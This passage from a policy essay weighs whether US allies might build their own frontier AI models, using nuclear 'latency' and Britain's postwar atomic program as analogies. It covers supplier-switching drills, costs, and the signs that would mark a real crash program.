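4. **Practice switching.** Governments would buy some open-source AI and change suppliers routinely, so that they could do it in an emergency.
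5. **Agree on a trigger.** The members would decide in advance what kind of disruption should start a rapid build-up, much as Article 5 of the NATO treaty says what happens after an armed attack.

The fourth element is cheap and sensible regardless of the merits of the rest. An office that has changed models twice in the past year will cope with another order like the one in June much better than one that has never tried.

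The comparison with Japan is weak because plutonium lasts for thousands of years, while nearly everything that makes up AI latency goes out of date. Chips wear out or become too slow, engineers take other jobs, and last year's open-weight model may not be good enough next year. Maintaining AI latency therefore requires continual spending. An ally also couldn't count on buying chips after a crisis began, since a president who withheld the models might withhold the chips as well.

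In November 2026 CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's center for security research, published a roadmap proposing a medium-sized British open-weight model, a step between latency and a full program. British engineers would get practice building a model, and public bodies could run it without anyone's permission. It would not replace Mythos 5 for finding software flaws, so Britain would still need access to American models for the work where quality matters most.

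It is also unclear whether latency would last. Japan stopped at latency, but Britain's first reactor and France's plutonium plan turned out to be steps toward a bomb. A European laboratory with good engineers and a national mission would probably ask for more chips too. For Washington, then, AI latency may not be a harmless substitute for an independent program.

### Britain could not afford a bomb either

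People who expect allies to build frontier models despite the cost can point to Britain. In 1946 the country was short of dollars, coal and steel, and Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps told their colleagues that it could not afford an enrichment plant, but it went on to build both the plant and the bomb.

The reply is strong against the claim that allies can't find the money. Dalton and Cripps had reason to worry about scarce materials, but Britain's whole program took only about a thousandth of national output. Modern estimates that sound prohibitive can also be small relative to the economy. Ward-Jackson and McBride call a fully European set of digital technologies unfeasible because it would cost an estimated $300 billion over ten years. That is about 0.14 percent of the EU's output of around $21 trillion a year, a larger share than Britain spent on its atomic program but a smaller one than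 the Americans spent on theirs. Europe could pay that if its governments thought their survival depended on it.

It works less well against the other obstacles. Attlee's Britain had more uranium ore than it could use and, given time, could make nearly everything else it needed. Britain today could not build an advanced chip factory in five years, however determined it was. Attlee also needed only a bomb that worked, not one better than the newest American design.

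Attlee's ministers feared an atomic attack that they couldn't rely on anyone else to answer, and no substitute for their own bomb was for sale. They also kept the decision from Parliament for sixteen months, so they never had to justify spending the money on a bomb rather than on houses or hospitals. Today, a government that wanted to spend £3 billion a year on its own frontier model would have to explain in public why an American subscription and a free Chinese model weren't enough.

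So the reply succeeds if the aim is a capable national model that an ally fully controls, but it mostly fails if the aim is to match the best American models year after year. "Will not" describes the allies' position better than "cannot", at least while they can still buy both the models and the chips. Attlee's committee approved a reactor within five months of Hiroshima, whereas in October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology was still urging the British government to draw up an AI sovereignty plan. Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, reports the council's warning that without urgent action Britain risks becoming a "high-value AI customer".

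### From latency to a full program

Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest that events such as sudden export restrictions or a loss of access that affects critical services might set off a rapid build-up. The June order would have counted as such an event, loosely defined, but no ally responded with a crash program. Large announced funding totals are not a reliable sign of a crash program, since governments may have committed only a small part of the money, as with the EU's gigafactories.

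Better evidence would be things that cost a government a lot and are of little use for anything except a frontier model:

- **Chips for one team.** A government gives a single laboratory the exclusive use of 100,000 or more advanced chips. Time on shared supercomputers, which is what EFAI and British startups get, is much more compatible with latency.
- **Money for the next model as well.** A budget covers several generations of training, at a cost of billions a year. One large grant could produce a single model that is soon out of date.
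- **A change from adapting to training.** State-backed engineers stop relying on Qwen or Llama and train their own models at close to the largest current scale.
- **Secrecy.** A publicly funded laboratory stops publishing its methods and keeps its weights to itself. EFAI has promised open research, so a closed branch would be a significant change, much like the French weapons office with the dull name.
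- **Chips that Washington can't withhold.** An ally builds up a large reserve, or pays extra for worse chips that contain no American technology.
- **Recruitment from American companies.** A government matches Californian salaries to bring its own citizens home.
- **Turning down a good offer.** Washington offers guaranteed access on reasonable terms and the ally refuses, as de Gaulle refused Polaris.
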